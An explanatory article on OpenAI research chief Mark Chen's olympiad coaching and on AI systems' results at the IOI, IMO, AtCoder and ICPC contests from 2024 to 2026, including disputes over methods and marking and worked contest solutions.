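# Mark Chen on competition mathematics, programming olympiads and AI milestones

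## Chen's coaching and OpenAI's first contest measurements, to mid-2025

Mark Chen is the chief research officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He also helps coach the United States team for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for school students. Since 2024 OpenAI has run its language models on the same kind of contest. Jakub Pachocki (2025), the company's chief scientist, listed gold medals for the models at the IOI and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), second place in a final for open-ended programming problems, and a full score at the world championship for university teams. Chen has presented such results as signs that the models can reason broadly and will become able to do research. Critics have questioned both the results and the forecast.

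### From school mathematics to coaching

Chen competed in mathematics at school and arrived at university with "all the hubris of a mathematician", as he told the podcast Core Memory in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). A roommate talked him into his first coding class. On another podcast, Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 7*, he said this was towards the end of his degree and called himself a late bloomer. He never competed for his university. He started entering programming contests after graduation, when he and his college friends competed online every weekend, mostly to keep in touch. He found he had a talent for it, began writing problems for the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), which selects and trains the American IOI team, and eventually coached the team.

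Speaker biographies of Chen from MIT Technology Review and the OECD, in *Mark Chen*, both list an MIT degree in mathematics with computer science, which matches his own account. A biography that lists Caltech or New York University conflicts with these sources. After MIT, he worked in finance for five or six years, then joined OpenAI in 2018. According to Innovators Under 35's *Mark Chen* (2025), he led work there on image generation and on Codex, a model that writes computer code, before taking charge of the effort to build models that reason in steps.

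When the Core Memory interviewer called Chen the coach of the national team, he corrected this to "One of the coaches." He said the students motivate themselves, so the job is mostly strategy and helping them keep clear heads. A contestant will have good and bad hours within a single contest and can't dwell on the bad ones. Chen sees researchers in much the same way, except that they have good and bad months, and he thinks much of managing either group is keeping up morale. This matters in his work at OpenAI, where he and Pachocki rank about 300 projects every month or two and have to tell some researchers that theirs will get no computing power.

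Chen slightly misremembered the US team's record at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). In December 2025 he recalled a "very spiky team, I think, two years ago" and believed it had won the olympiad. The IOI has no official team title, because its 2024 regulations define a competition for individual contestants, and enthusiasts work out country rankings afterwards by adding up scores. On those unofficial totals, the United States came first in 2024, a year later than Chen recalled, with 1,693.38 points. In 2023 it came second with 1,624.5, behind China with 1,997.5, according to the table that kylychbek posted on the contest site Codeforces. At the 2025 IOI the American students won one gold medal, two silvers and a bronze, as USACO reported in *2025-2026 Finalists Announced*.

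### Four contests, and what a machine can learn from them

Each country sends up to four students to the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). They get three problems on each of two days, with five hours a day. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks, which are usually easier versions of the full problem. Contestants can submit up to 50 times per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. In 2024, according to IOI statistics, 362 students took part, and the medal thresholds, out of 600 points, were 359.71 for gold, 289.31 for silver and 216.97 for bronze.

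The IMO also sets school students six problems over two days, but they answer with written proofs, which people mark out of 42. It is the larger event, with 609 students from 108 countries competing in 2024, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *USA Earns First Place at 65th International Mathematical Olympiad* (2024). The ICPC World Finals are for university students in teams of three, who had five hours for twelve problems in 2025. Their programs earn credit only if they pass every test. The AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational event in Japan, has two divisions. The algorithm division requires exact solutions, as the ICPC does. In the heuristic division, contestants work on one open-ended problem that nobody expects to solve perfectly, and the best score wins.

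Programming contests suit reinforcement learning unusually well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that earn higher scores. This requires many thousands of scores. A computer can score a contest program by running it against a set of tests. A long proof can't be checked this way, which is one reason the IMO was a different sort of challenge.

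The problems are also new each year, and the problem setters try to make them unlike earlier ones. In the Arm interview, Chen drew on his own experience and called them "anti-pattern problems", because if a known set of techniques fitted a problem, every contestant would already know how to solve it. A contest is therefore a fair test of a model only if the model's training data ends before the contest. The fixed time puts all the human contestants on the same footing, but it constrains a machine much less, because a company can run many copies of a model side by side during the same ten hours. Any contest score for a model therefore has to be read together with its test-time compute, meaning the computing used while the model answers, through longer reasoning or many parallel attempts.

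### The 2024 IOI experiment

OpenAI entered the 2024 IOI with the organisers' permission, submitting its solutions through a portal hosted by a member of the technical committee. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the entry and lists Chen under "Leadership" with Pachocki and two others. The company started from o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before it answers. While developing o1, OpenAI had found that scores in competition mathematics rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute.

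For the olympiad it built a specialised version, o1-ioi. Engineers continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems and on the IOI's submission format. Then they wrapped the model in a selection procedure of their own design:

1. They split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 candidate programs for each one.
2. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs, and others to check that the inputs were legal. Candidates that gave identical outputs on all the generated inputs went into the same cluster.
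3. A formula ranked the clusters. It combined a learned estimate of each program's quality with penalties for failing tests and for submissions already spent on that cluster. The team tuned the weights on earlier years' olympiads.
4. The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, rotating through the subtasks from the hardest down and dropping each one once it was solved.

With 50 submissions per problem chosen by the selection procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile and about four points short of a bronze medal. Choosing the 50 at random would have averaged 156 points, so the procedure added nearly 60. OpenAI then raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection procedure. The score rose to 362.14, just over the gold threshold.

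I would be easy to read that second number as a gold medal with an asterisk, but it measures something different.

 

IOI scoring keeps the best result on each subtask, so an entrant that can submit all its programs doesn't need to know which ones are right. The 149-point gap between the two scores therefore comes from subtasks for which o1-ioi had generated a good enough program but failed to select it.

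Human contestants very rarely reach even the ordinary limit, an organiser told the delegations, according to the International Olympiad in Informatics' *Minutes of the Meetings* (2024). On the first day, 370 contestants made a little over 8,000 submissions, or about seven per person per problem.

OpenAI later ran a version of o3, the successor to o1, on the same six problems with a much simpler set-up. The model received each problem whole and made 1,024 attempts at it, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computing. It scored 395.64 within the normal submission limit, about 36 points above the gold threshold. The training data ended before the olympiad, and OpenAI searched it for the problems and found none. o3 had developed on its own some of the methods that engineers had written by hand for o1-ioi. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slower but simpler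 program and compared their outputs.

OpenAI concluded from this that large-scale reinforcement learning was enough and that hand-written contest strategies were unnecessary. The first claim is better supported than the second. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing than o1, so the comparison changes both the model and the selection method, and it does not show how many points the old procedure might have added to the new model. Also, o3 did not work like a lone contestant, since it made a thousand parallel attempts and had fifty submissions per problem. Still, a model without any procedure built for the IOI beat one with an elaborate procedure by a wide margin.

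The same paper includes a first piece of evidence on whether the skill carries over to other work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. Fixing these issues is closer to a programmer's job than solving olympiad problems is, though the result is still code that a computer can test.

### What the Codeforces ratings measure

Between olympiads OpenAI relied on Codeforces, which hosts live programming contests and rates its users on a scale similar to the Elo system in chess. In the standard Elo formula, the probability that competitor A finishes above competitor B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R stands for a rating. A lead of 400 points means finishing ahead about 91% of the time. These are the ratings in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*:

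| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

None of these systems earned its rating in live competition. When OpenAI announced the o3 figure in December 2024, it had not yet explained the method, and the Codeforces user di_z asked whether the problems were old or new and suggested entering the models in live rounds. The paper explained two months later that OpenAI had simulated twelve contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than o3's training data, with ten submissions allowed per problem. Codeforces rewards speed, and a model can attempt every problem at once,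 so OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts.

That seems a reasonable correction. Test-time compute is a bigger qualification. o3 made 1,162 attempts at each problem, and a learned scoring function chose which ten to submit. On one problem, only six attempts were correct. Ten picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, yet the scoring function ranked a correct program first. The 2724 rating therefore describes the model combined with extensive sampling and a good filter. OpenAI estimated that this combination would rank among the top 200 active competitors, still clearly behind the very best.

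### Chen and Pachocki overtaken

Chen presented o3 with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a livestream on 20 December 2024. Willison (2024) described in *Live blog* a slide that showed Codeforces ratings of 2727 for o3 and 1891 for o1. The paper gives o1 a rating of 1673, which Codeforces users were already discussing in September 2024 under a post by sberens. The slide's higher rating was therefore probably for a later version of o1.

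The transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing* has no speaker labels, but the context makes one exchange clear enough. A speaker introduces "Mark" as a competitive programmer who still coaches and asks for his rating, and the answer is "I think my best at a comparable site was about 2500". By the Elo formula, a competitor at 2727 would finish ahead of one at 2500 nearly four times in five, although Chen's rating came from a different site and the scales may not match. One of the two presenters added that o3 had also passed Pachocki, and that one person at OpenAI was still above 3000. *o3 oh my*, by thezvi, credits Altman with the joke that followed, about having a few more months to enjoy that lead.

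By his own account, Chen still had one result better than o3's. Asked for his best score on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, he said he had once got everything right. o3 scored 96.7% on the same exam, typically missing a single question.

A year later Chen told the Core Memory interviewer that OpenAI had tracked contest performance throughout its work on reasoning models. The models started at about the level of an average competitor. Chen then walked into a meeting and saw that they had passed his own performance, which he called a shock. Pachocki was "still a bit smug", but the models passed him too within a month or two. The published ratings fit this account. The best rating for o1-ioi was 2214, well below Chen's, and o3 was above both men by December 2024. Asked whether there was some sadness in it, Chen answered "yes and no" and joked that he might be getting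 his revenge, since he had never been at the very top himself. He expects people to keep competing, because the best competitors have always done it for fun.

He was more interested in the difference between what is hard for the models and what is hard for people. He mentioned an IOI problem he remembered as "messages", which was so ad hoc that he hadn't expected a model to solve it, and said it was one of the easier ones for the AI. This is presumably *Message*, from 2024, in which a program must get a message through a channel where an adversary controls nearly half the bits of every packet. OpenAI's paper partly supports him. With the relaxed submission limit, o1-ioi didn't fully solve the problem, but it scored 79.64 out of 100, well above its average of about 60 per problem.

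The interviewer then asked whether this resembled AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves no professional would have expected. Chen thought so and gave an example from physics. Soon after GPT-5 Pro was released in 2025, he had challenged a sceptical physicist friend to try the model on something ambitious. The friend gave it his latest paper, and after 30 minutes the model "just got it". The friend's reaction reminded Chen of Lee Sedol facing AlphaGo's move 37.

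## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad result and the dispute over it

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's IMO problems. Chen shared the news on X, writing that the model produced its proofs in plain English, without formal code, and that it differed from the narrower systems of earlier contests because OpenAI had built it "to reason broadly, far beyond contest problems".

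The best known of those narrower systems were Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together scored 28 out of 42 points in 2024, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the systems then took up to three days to solve some of them. OpenAI's o1-ioi, which used a hand-written selection procedure, was also a narrow system.

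Chen claims in his post that OpenAI used general techniques, not ones made for this contest, and that the skill carries over to other work. Six olympiad problems can't settle whether the skill carries over. Whether the techniques were general depends on how OpenAI got its score, and its researchers said a fair amount about that.

### What OpenAI did

Alexander Wei, who led the project, described the test conditions in a thread reproduced in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). The model had two 4.5-hour sessions, as the students did, with no tools or internet access. It read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved problems 1 to 5 and submitted nothing for problem 6. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score. The model's total was 35 points, exactly the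 gold threshold. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that 26 of the 630 students scored higher.

Wei explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast interview with the core team of Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, that OpenAI had hired the medallists itself. The ideas had started to come together about six months earlier, and the push for the IMO took about two months. OpenAI's earlier reinforcement learning had concentrated on tasks that a program can score. Wei's technique improved results on long proofs and other work that is hard to verify. The team also greatly increased test-time compute. Brown wrote that o1 had thought for seconds and the new model thought for hours. Several processes worked in parallel, with what Brown called a "multi-agent component". He said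 that all these techniques were general-purpose and that OpenAI had used them in other systems or planned to.

Brown also disclosed that the preceding months of work had involved "collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data", which he said would go into future models as well. This isn't the same as training for the IMO, but it means the model had special preparation in mathematics, even if the techniques would work elsewhere.

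The team didn't explain how the training scored proofs that no program can check, which was central to the advance they described. They also didn't disclose the number of parallel attempts, how the system chose which proof to submit, or the cost. In July 2025, Chen's claim about the method therefore depended on statements by OpenAI's own researchers.

### Tao's objection and the Gemini experiment

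The mathematician Terence Tao, himself an IMO gold medallist, objected to treating AI capability as a single quantity. Tao argued on the social network Mastodon that it can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help a system gets and with how people report the results. He imagined a team leader who bends the olympiad's rules for six students. They might then reach gold reliably when they would struggle for bronze under exam conditions. Here are his changes to the rules, set against what OpenAI disclosed about its run:

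| Tao's change to the rules | OpenAI's 2025 run |
|---|---|
| More time, or a machine that speeds up time for the students | Same hours as the students; total computing undisclosed |
| Rewriting the problems in an easier form | Official statements |
| Calculators, textbooks, proof software, internet | None |
| Students work together on a problem | Parallel computing with a multi-agent part; details withheld |
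| Hints and steering from the leader | Proofs posted, prompts not |
| Submitting only the best of several solutions | Selection method undisclosed |
| Withdrawing silently if it goes badly | Attempt disclosed only after the contest |

Tao added that he had no particular company in mind and wouldn't comment on self-reported results unless the companies had disclosed their methods beforehand. OpenAI answered that it had followed the students' rules. That is a good answer about time, tools and problem statements, but not about parallel work and selection, because a student can't make several attempts at once and hand in the best one. This difference matters a lot for comparing the model with students, but less for judging what OpenAI could get a machine to do.

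An experiment by two researchers shows how large the effect of procedure can be. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, took Google's publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro and did no further training. They only wrote prompts and a program to call the model repeatedly:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
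2. It reviews and improves its own work. This gives it a second allowance of reasoning, which it needs because a typical IMO problem uses up more than the 32,768 tokens (word fragments) that Gemini allows at a time.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as a marker and lists errors and gaps.
4. The model revises the proof and the marker reads it again. The program accepts a proof only if it passes five checks.

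With this procedure, Gemini solved the same five problems as OpenAI's model. In a later version of the paper, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 also solved those five. The testing group MathArena had earlier let each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick its own best, and the scores were only 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5.

The experiment has weaknesses. Huang and Yang at first told Gemini to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. They later solved both without these hints, using more computation. They ran the procedure repeatedly until it produced a correct solution, and don't say how many runs that took. GPT-5 came out after the olympiad, so its training data may have included the problems. They offer the proofs themselves as evidence, with no outside marking. They also give the score as 85.7%, although five problems out of six is 83.3%.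 The best support comes from MathArena, which ran their published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, held after the code's release. Gemini scored 94.5% with the procedure, enough for third place among 434 participants, and 57.7% without it.

If a publicly available general-purpose model could solve the five problems with prompting alone, Chen's claim that OpenAI did so without a special olympiad system is easy to believe. However, the score alone is then weak evidence that OpenAI's new training technique was necessary.

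### Whether the proofs deserved 35 points

OpenAI's score was exactly at the gold threshold, so losing one point on any of its five proofs would have reduced it to silver. At the IMO, markers called coordinators work from confidential marking schemes, discuss each score with the team's leader and compare notes with other coordinators. The three former medallists who marked OpenAI's proofs could do none of this. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a survey, still distinguishes OpenAI's score, which former medallists marked, from DeepMind's equal score, which had official certification.

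The score is still probably right. OpenAI posted the proofs, so anyone could look for mistakes. One reader commenting on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* went through both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks for all of them, though OpenAI's proof of problem 4 was roundabout.

### Burnham's objection: the wrong problems

Greg Burnham of the research institute Epoch AI accepted the score but questioned its value as evidence. His *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses the MOHS scale, on which the American olympiad coach Evan Chen (not Mark Chen) rates problem difficulty in steps of 5. Problems 1 to 5 were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and Problem 6 was rated 50. Only one other year since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that period were rated 50 or higher.

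AI systems had already solved harder problems than these five. Google's Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad by May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Problem 6 was far harder than anything a machine had solved. The exam therefore had no problem of the right difficulty to reveal a new ability, which Burnham put down to bad luck. Before the contest, in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, he had distinguished results that would generate hype from those that would provide new information.

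Evan Chen, a coordinator for problem 3, took much the same view. Writing as vEnhance (2025) in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, he congratulated the AI researchers on their progress since 2024 but found comparisons with human medals "more distracting than helpful". He recalled waking at 5 a.m. and having a full solution by 6, though he normally counts himself lucky to solve a problem in that position within 4.5 hours. In the final ranking, 45 students tied on 35 points.

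Burnham's phrase for problems like this one is that they give way if you "just do what's obvious". Problem 3 concerns functions f that take positive integers to positive integers, such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) ≤ cn always holds. The obvious thing is to put in simple values and see what comes out:

1. Put a = b = n. Then f(n) divides n^n, so every prime factor of f(n) is also a factor of n.
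2. Put a = p, a prime. If f(p) is greater than 1, it follows that p divides b − f(b) for every b. If this happens for infinitely many primes, f(n) = n throughout. If not, f(p) = 1 for all large primes, and a short argument extends this to every odd prime.
3. In that remaining case, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). Put a = n and b = r. Then r must divide r^n − 1, which is impossible, so f(n) is a power of 2.
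4. Put a = n and b = 3. Since f(3) = 1, f(n) divides 3^n − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 3^n − 1 is never more than 4n, so f(n) ≤ 4n.
5. The function with f(4) = 16, f(n) = 2 for all other even n and f(n) = 1 for odd n meets the condition and reaches the bound at n = 4. So c = 4.

OpenAI's model took essentially this route. At step 3 it made the same substitution and finished with "difference -1 mod r, impossible. So cannot." Its reasoning is what a student would write, but its language is closer to private notes than to the clear English of Mark Chen's post. Wei called the style "a little atrocious". The team considered having ChatGPT tidy the proofs but decided to post the originals.

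Human and machine proofs differed more on problem 1, the easiest for people. The task is to find how many lines of a certain kind can appear among n lines that cover a triangular array of points. When n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same sort, so the problem reduces to n = 3, which can be done by hand. Evan Chen explained that reduction in a sentence, while the proofs from OpenAI and Google used paragraphs of algebra. Burnham suspected that the models can't picture the smaller triangle as a person does. But the reader who went through problems 1, 4 and 5 thought OpenAI's solution to problem 1 was very human and found only Google's unusual.

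Hardly anyone had expected the result. Brown recalled that two months before the contest, a colleague gave the model less than a one-in-three chance of gold and declined to bet against it only out of loyalty to the team. This surprise does not fully answer Burnham, because it was about whether a model could win gold, and the same model might not have done so on an exam with an ordinary spread of difficulty.

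Burnham did credit OpenAI and Google with progress in reliability. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, no program could check the proofs, and all five had no logical gaps. OpenAI's model also returned "no answer" on problem 6, after the team had used a lot of computing on it. Earlier models would usually have made something up. Wei counted this among the early signs that his approach was working. It seems to me the best evidence in the episode for Chen's idea of a broader method, because people need trustworthy answers in many fields where no program can check them. However, the reliability may come partly from the undisclosed selection step.

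### Contest proofs and formal proofs

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, was less impressed. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, she compared the models, which generate several solutions and pick one, to students who work separately and then hand in the best paper. She quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing and any human involvement. She also wrote that the exam takes nine hours, while research questions can take nine years. OpenAI's team agreed with her on this last point. Wei estimated that an IMO problem takes a gifted student about 1.5 hours and a research result takes about 1,500 hours, and he called the gap intimidating.

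Riehl's remaining objection is to the absence of formal code, which Chen had advertised as a feature. A language model can write an argument that sounds right but isn't, and she won't trust one with a proof she can't check herself. She would rather have proofs in Lean, where software rejects any gap. Brown and Wei didn't dispute Lean's value, but they avoided it because far more of the world's problems allow informal reasoning than can be formalized. That is a sensible choice for a company that wants general methods, but it leaves mathematicians to check pages of proof themselves.

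### The early announcement

OpenAI published its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals, according to *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer marker who thought the students deserved more time as the focus of attention. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said his company had held back because the IMO's board had asked laboratories to wait until the results were independently verified and the students had received due recognition, as Willison reported. Brown replied that OpenAI had spoken to a board member, who asked only that it wait until after the ceremony, and that it had complied. He added that the IMO had invited OpenAI to a Lean version of the contest, which it declined, and had never offered one in ordinary language. OpenAI could have asked. In a June forum discussion, Myers and Buzzard (2025), Joseph Myers wrote that developers who wanted independent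 marking should already have approached the organisers. DeepMind had arranged this, and Dolinar confirmed its 35 points in a statement carried by Dawn (2025). Even so, the volunteer marker called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because having a few coordinators check proofs is not the full IMO process.

### The 2026 olympiad

Richard Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), had solved all six problems at the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report published by GMA Network.

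The conditions were stricter than in 2025. Companies had to submit their solutions within a time limit and received the problems only after the students had sat the exam. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention during testing and that the IMO's organisers marked the solutions. These conditions address several of Tao's concerns, but neither Xiaohongshu nor the chip company NVIDIA, which also entered, described any cap on computing or parallel attempts.

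*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry, a system that scored 30 points from the official markers, one above that year's gold threshold. The system began with 384 attempts at each problem. Models then criticised and revised the most promising proofs for up to eight rounds, and the system used 48 separate judgements to choose between the finalists. The run took about 4,800 GPU hours. Two of the three model versions had extra training on proofs, so this system was more specialised than the one Chen had described.

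The NVIDIA team also tested how well models can mark their own work. Its internal marker and a jury of models from other companies both gave the entry about 32 points. The difference from the official score came from problems 3 and 6, where the models gave more credit to proofs that the official markers gave one point each. Self-checking worked well only on the four problems the system could solve.

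Stronger evidence for general methods comes from tests outside the official contest. AutoFyn is a program that manages a model's work on long tasks, and *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes runs of five models on the 2026 problems, which appeared after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a model on general release, completed the exam both with AutoFyn and with Anthropic's ordinary coding tool. Another AI model checked each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the checks. So by 2026 a general-purpose model could do the whole exam without a system built for it. This makes Chen's account of 2025 more believable, though it can't confirm what OpenAI did that year. The procedure still made a large difference for weaker models. The same GLM 5.2 model scored 20.7 points with its maker's coding tool and 32.0 with AutoFyn.

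The time limit also mattered. Moshkov and colleagues left their system running after the 4.5-hour limit, and nearly four hours later it found a better solution to problem 6. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave that solution four points out of seven.

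## AtCoder, the IOI and the ICPC finals, from July 2025

Shortly before the IMO announcement in July 2025, an OpenAI model came second in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. The finalists had ten hours to get the best score they could on one open-ended problem. The model worked without human help and led for much of the contest before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known online as Psyho, overtook it and narrowly won. "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)", he wrote afterwards, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

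Chen called this result "quite underrated" in an interview with MIT Technology Review. He estimated that an IMO gold meant finishing in roughly the top 20 to 50, while this result was in the top two.

The arithmetic is about right. At the 2025 IMO, 26 students scored more than the model's 35 points and 45 scored exactly 35, so about 70 people won gold and the model would have tied for 27th place. AtCoder's organisers invited twelve people, and the model beat eleven of them. The IMO admits only school students, whereas AtCoder's finalists include adults who have competed for years, which also supports Chen's case.

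Second place on one problem is a small sample, and the heuristic division suits a machine. A program can score every attempt, so a model can keep changing its code and measuring the result for the full ten hours. Understanding AI noted that OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, so Chen's "top two" was true of one speciality within competitive programming. A commenter in the forum discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* complained that OpenAI had helped pay for the contest. Although the model lost, that is a fair reason to want more detail about the run.

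### The IMO model at the IOI

In August OpenAI entered the online track for AI systems at the 2025 IOI and scored above the gold threshold. It finished ahead of every other AI entrant and all but five of the 330 students, placing it in the 98th percentile. A year earlier its specially trained system had reached the 49th percentile.

How OpenAI got this score matters more for Chen's argument than the rank does. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that the company trained no model specifically for the olympiad and used several general reasoning models together. Noam Brown, of the IMO team, said the best of them was the model that had won IMO gold. OpenAI had found in its own tests that this model was also the strongest at programming, and entered it unchanged. Another model and a simple rule chose which programs to submit,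 within the students' limit of 50 per problem. This replaced the more elaborate procedure engineers had designed for 2024.

This is the best evidence from 2025 that OpenAI had a general method, because a system built only to write olympiad proofs would not also come sixth in a programming olympiad. It is weaker evidence that skill at proofs carried over to programming. "Unchanged" means that OpenAI did no further training for the IOI, but it had trained its reasoning models on programming since o1, so the IMO model had presumably practised programming a lot already. Brown's account, as reported, leaves out how many candidate programs the models wrote for each problem. In 2024 the number was 10,000 per subtask.

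The link between the IMO and AtCoder is looser. According to The Decoder, Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said that the reinforcement learning system behind the IMO model had also helped train the AtCoder model and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's entries in the two contests therefore shared a training system, but not necessarily a model.

Chen later described the year to Core Memory as a jump from "hundredth place last year to top five this year". That summary is loose, since the 2024 IOI entry finished in the middle of the field and the 2025 entry came sixth. He also said the summer's second-place finish was at Codeforces, apparently a slip for AtCoder.

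### Twelve out of twelve at the ICPC finals

The ICPC World Finals took place in Baku on 4 September 2025. OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems. St. Petersburg State University, the best of 139 student teams, solved eleven, and Google DeepMind's Gemini solved ten.

Chen's colleagues gave the public account of OpenAI's run. Mostafa Rohaninejad, whose statement Willison reproduced, said that GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions and the experimental model chose which to submit. OpenAI trained neither model specifically for the ICPC. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, each on the first submission, and the experimental model solved the remaining problem on the ninth. Ahmed El-Kishky, who led the research, said the models could run and test their code but had no internet access.

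El-Kishky said in an interview that the experimental model succeeded on its second attempt (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders*). Both figures could be right if GPT-5 made most of the failed submissions, but neither researcher explained the difference.

| | OpenAI at the IOI | OpenAI at the ICPC | Google DeepMind at the ICPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Sixth, against 330 students | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
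| Models | General reasoning models, including the IMO model | GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model | An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| Submissions | Up to 50 per problem | 20 in total | 17 for the ten problems solved |
| Choice of answers | Another model and a simple rule | The experimental model | Several agents tested code and revised it using all the attempts |
| Training | None for the contest, according to OpenAI | None for the contest, according to OpenAI | Included reinforcement learning on very hard programming problems |
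| Judging | Official online track | Official ICPC judge | Solutions confirmed by the ICPC |

On the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025), St. Petersburg made 21 submissions to solve eleven problems, one of them only at minute 298 of 300. The University of Tokyo, in second place, solved ten problems with eleven submissions. OpenAI's system was therefore accurate, but at least one student team wasted fewer submissions. Google's ten solved problems would have put it second, ahead of Tokyo on the time tiebreak.

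GPT-5's eleven solutions are good evidence of a general method, because GPT-5 was already a public product. However, customers don't have a stronger unreleased model to pick the best of its answers. Under a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings (2025), one user doubted that the public version could perform as well as claimed, saying that even the expensive Pro version had recently spent more than 40 minutes on the first problem of a top-division round without solving it.

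The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the models OpenAI used at the ICPC had earlier reached gold level at the IMO and IOI. That can't be true of the whole ensemble, which included GPT-5, because OpenAI attributed its IMO result to an experimental model and not to GPT-5. Pachocki more carefully credited the summer's results to a "family of general reasoning models". There is a direct statement that OpenAI used the same model at the IMO and the IOI, but the evidence that it also used that model at the ICPC is less exact.

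### What is easy for a machine

Gemini solved Problem C within half an hour, while no student team solved it. The task is to fill all the reservoirs fed by a network of ducts as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings.

The slowest reservoir determines the finishing time. If fᵢ(x) is the rate at which reservoir i fills under setting x, the aim is to make the smallest of these rates as large as possible. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, describe how Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, or weight wᵢ, and applied the minimax theorem, which in this case gives:

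max over x of minᵢ fᵢ(x) = min over w of [max over x of Σ wᵢfᵢ(x)]

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The right-hand side looks more complicated but is easier to compute. For fixed weights, dynamic programming finds the best duct setting by building it up from smaller parts of the network. The result is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so the program can search for the lowest point by repeatedly discarding part of the range.

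According to another comment under jonathanirvings's post, OpenAI said that GPT-5 also solved Problem C. If so, the problem that took OpenAI nine submissions was not C, and students had solved it, because St. Petersburg solved every problem except C. El-Kishky also said that some of the contest's problems were hard for people and easy for AI, and others were the reverse.

Chen made the same point with *Message*, the 2024 IOI problem that had surprised him. In the problem, Aisha wants to send Basma up to 1,024 bits in packets of 31 bits each. An adversary, Cleopatra, controls the same 15 positions in every packet and can change the bits there. Aisha knows which positions Cleopatra controls, but Basma knows only that there are 15. A program gets full marks if it never uses more than 66 packets, and the main subtask loses 5% of its remaining value for each packet beyond that.

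Yoneda and Yoneda (2024), in *IOI 2024 Solutions*, work up to the answer in stages:

1. Aisha can send one bit safely by filling a whole packet with copies of it. Cleopatra can change at most 15 of the 31, so the majority is always right. This is enough for short messages and earns 10 points.
2. Aisha can use 31 such packets to tell Basma which positions are safe. After that, each packet carries 16 bits of the message. The total is 96 packets, for 29.31 points.
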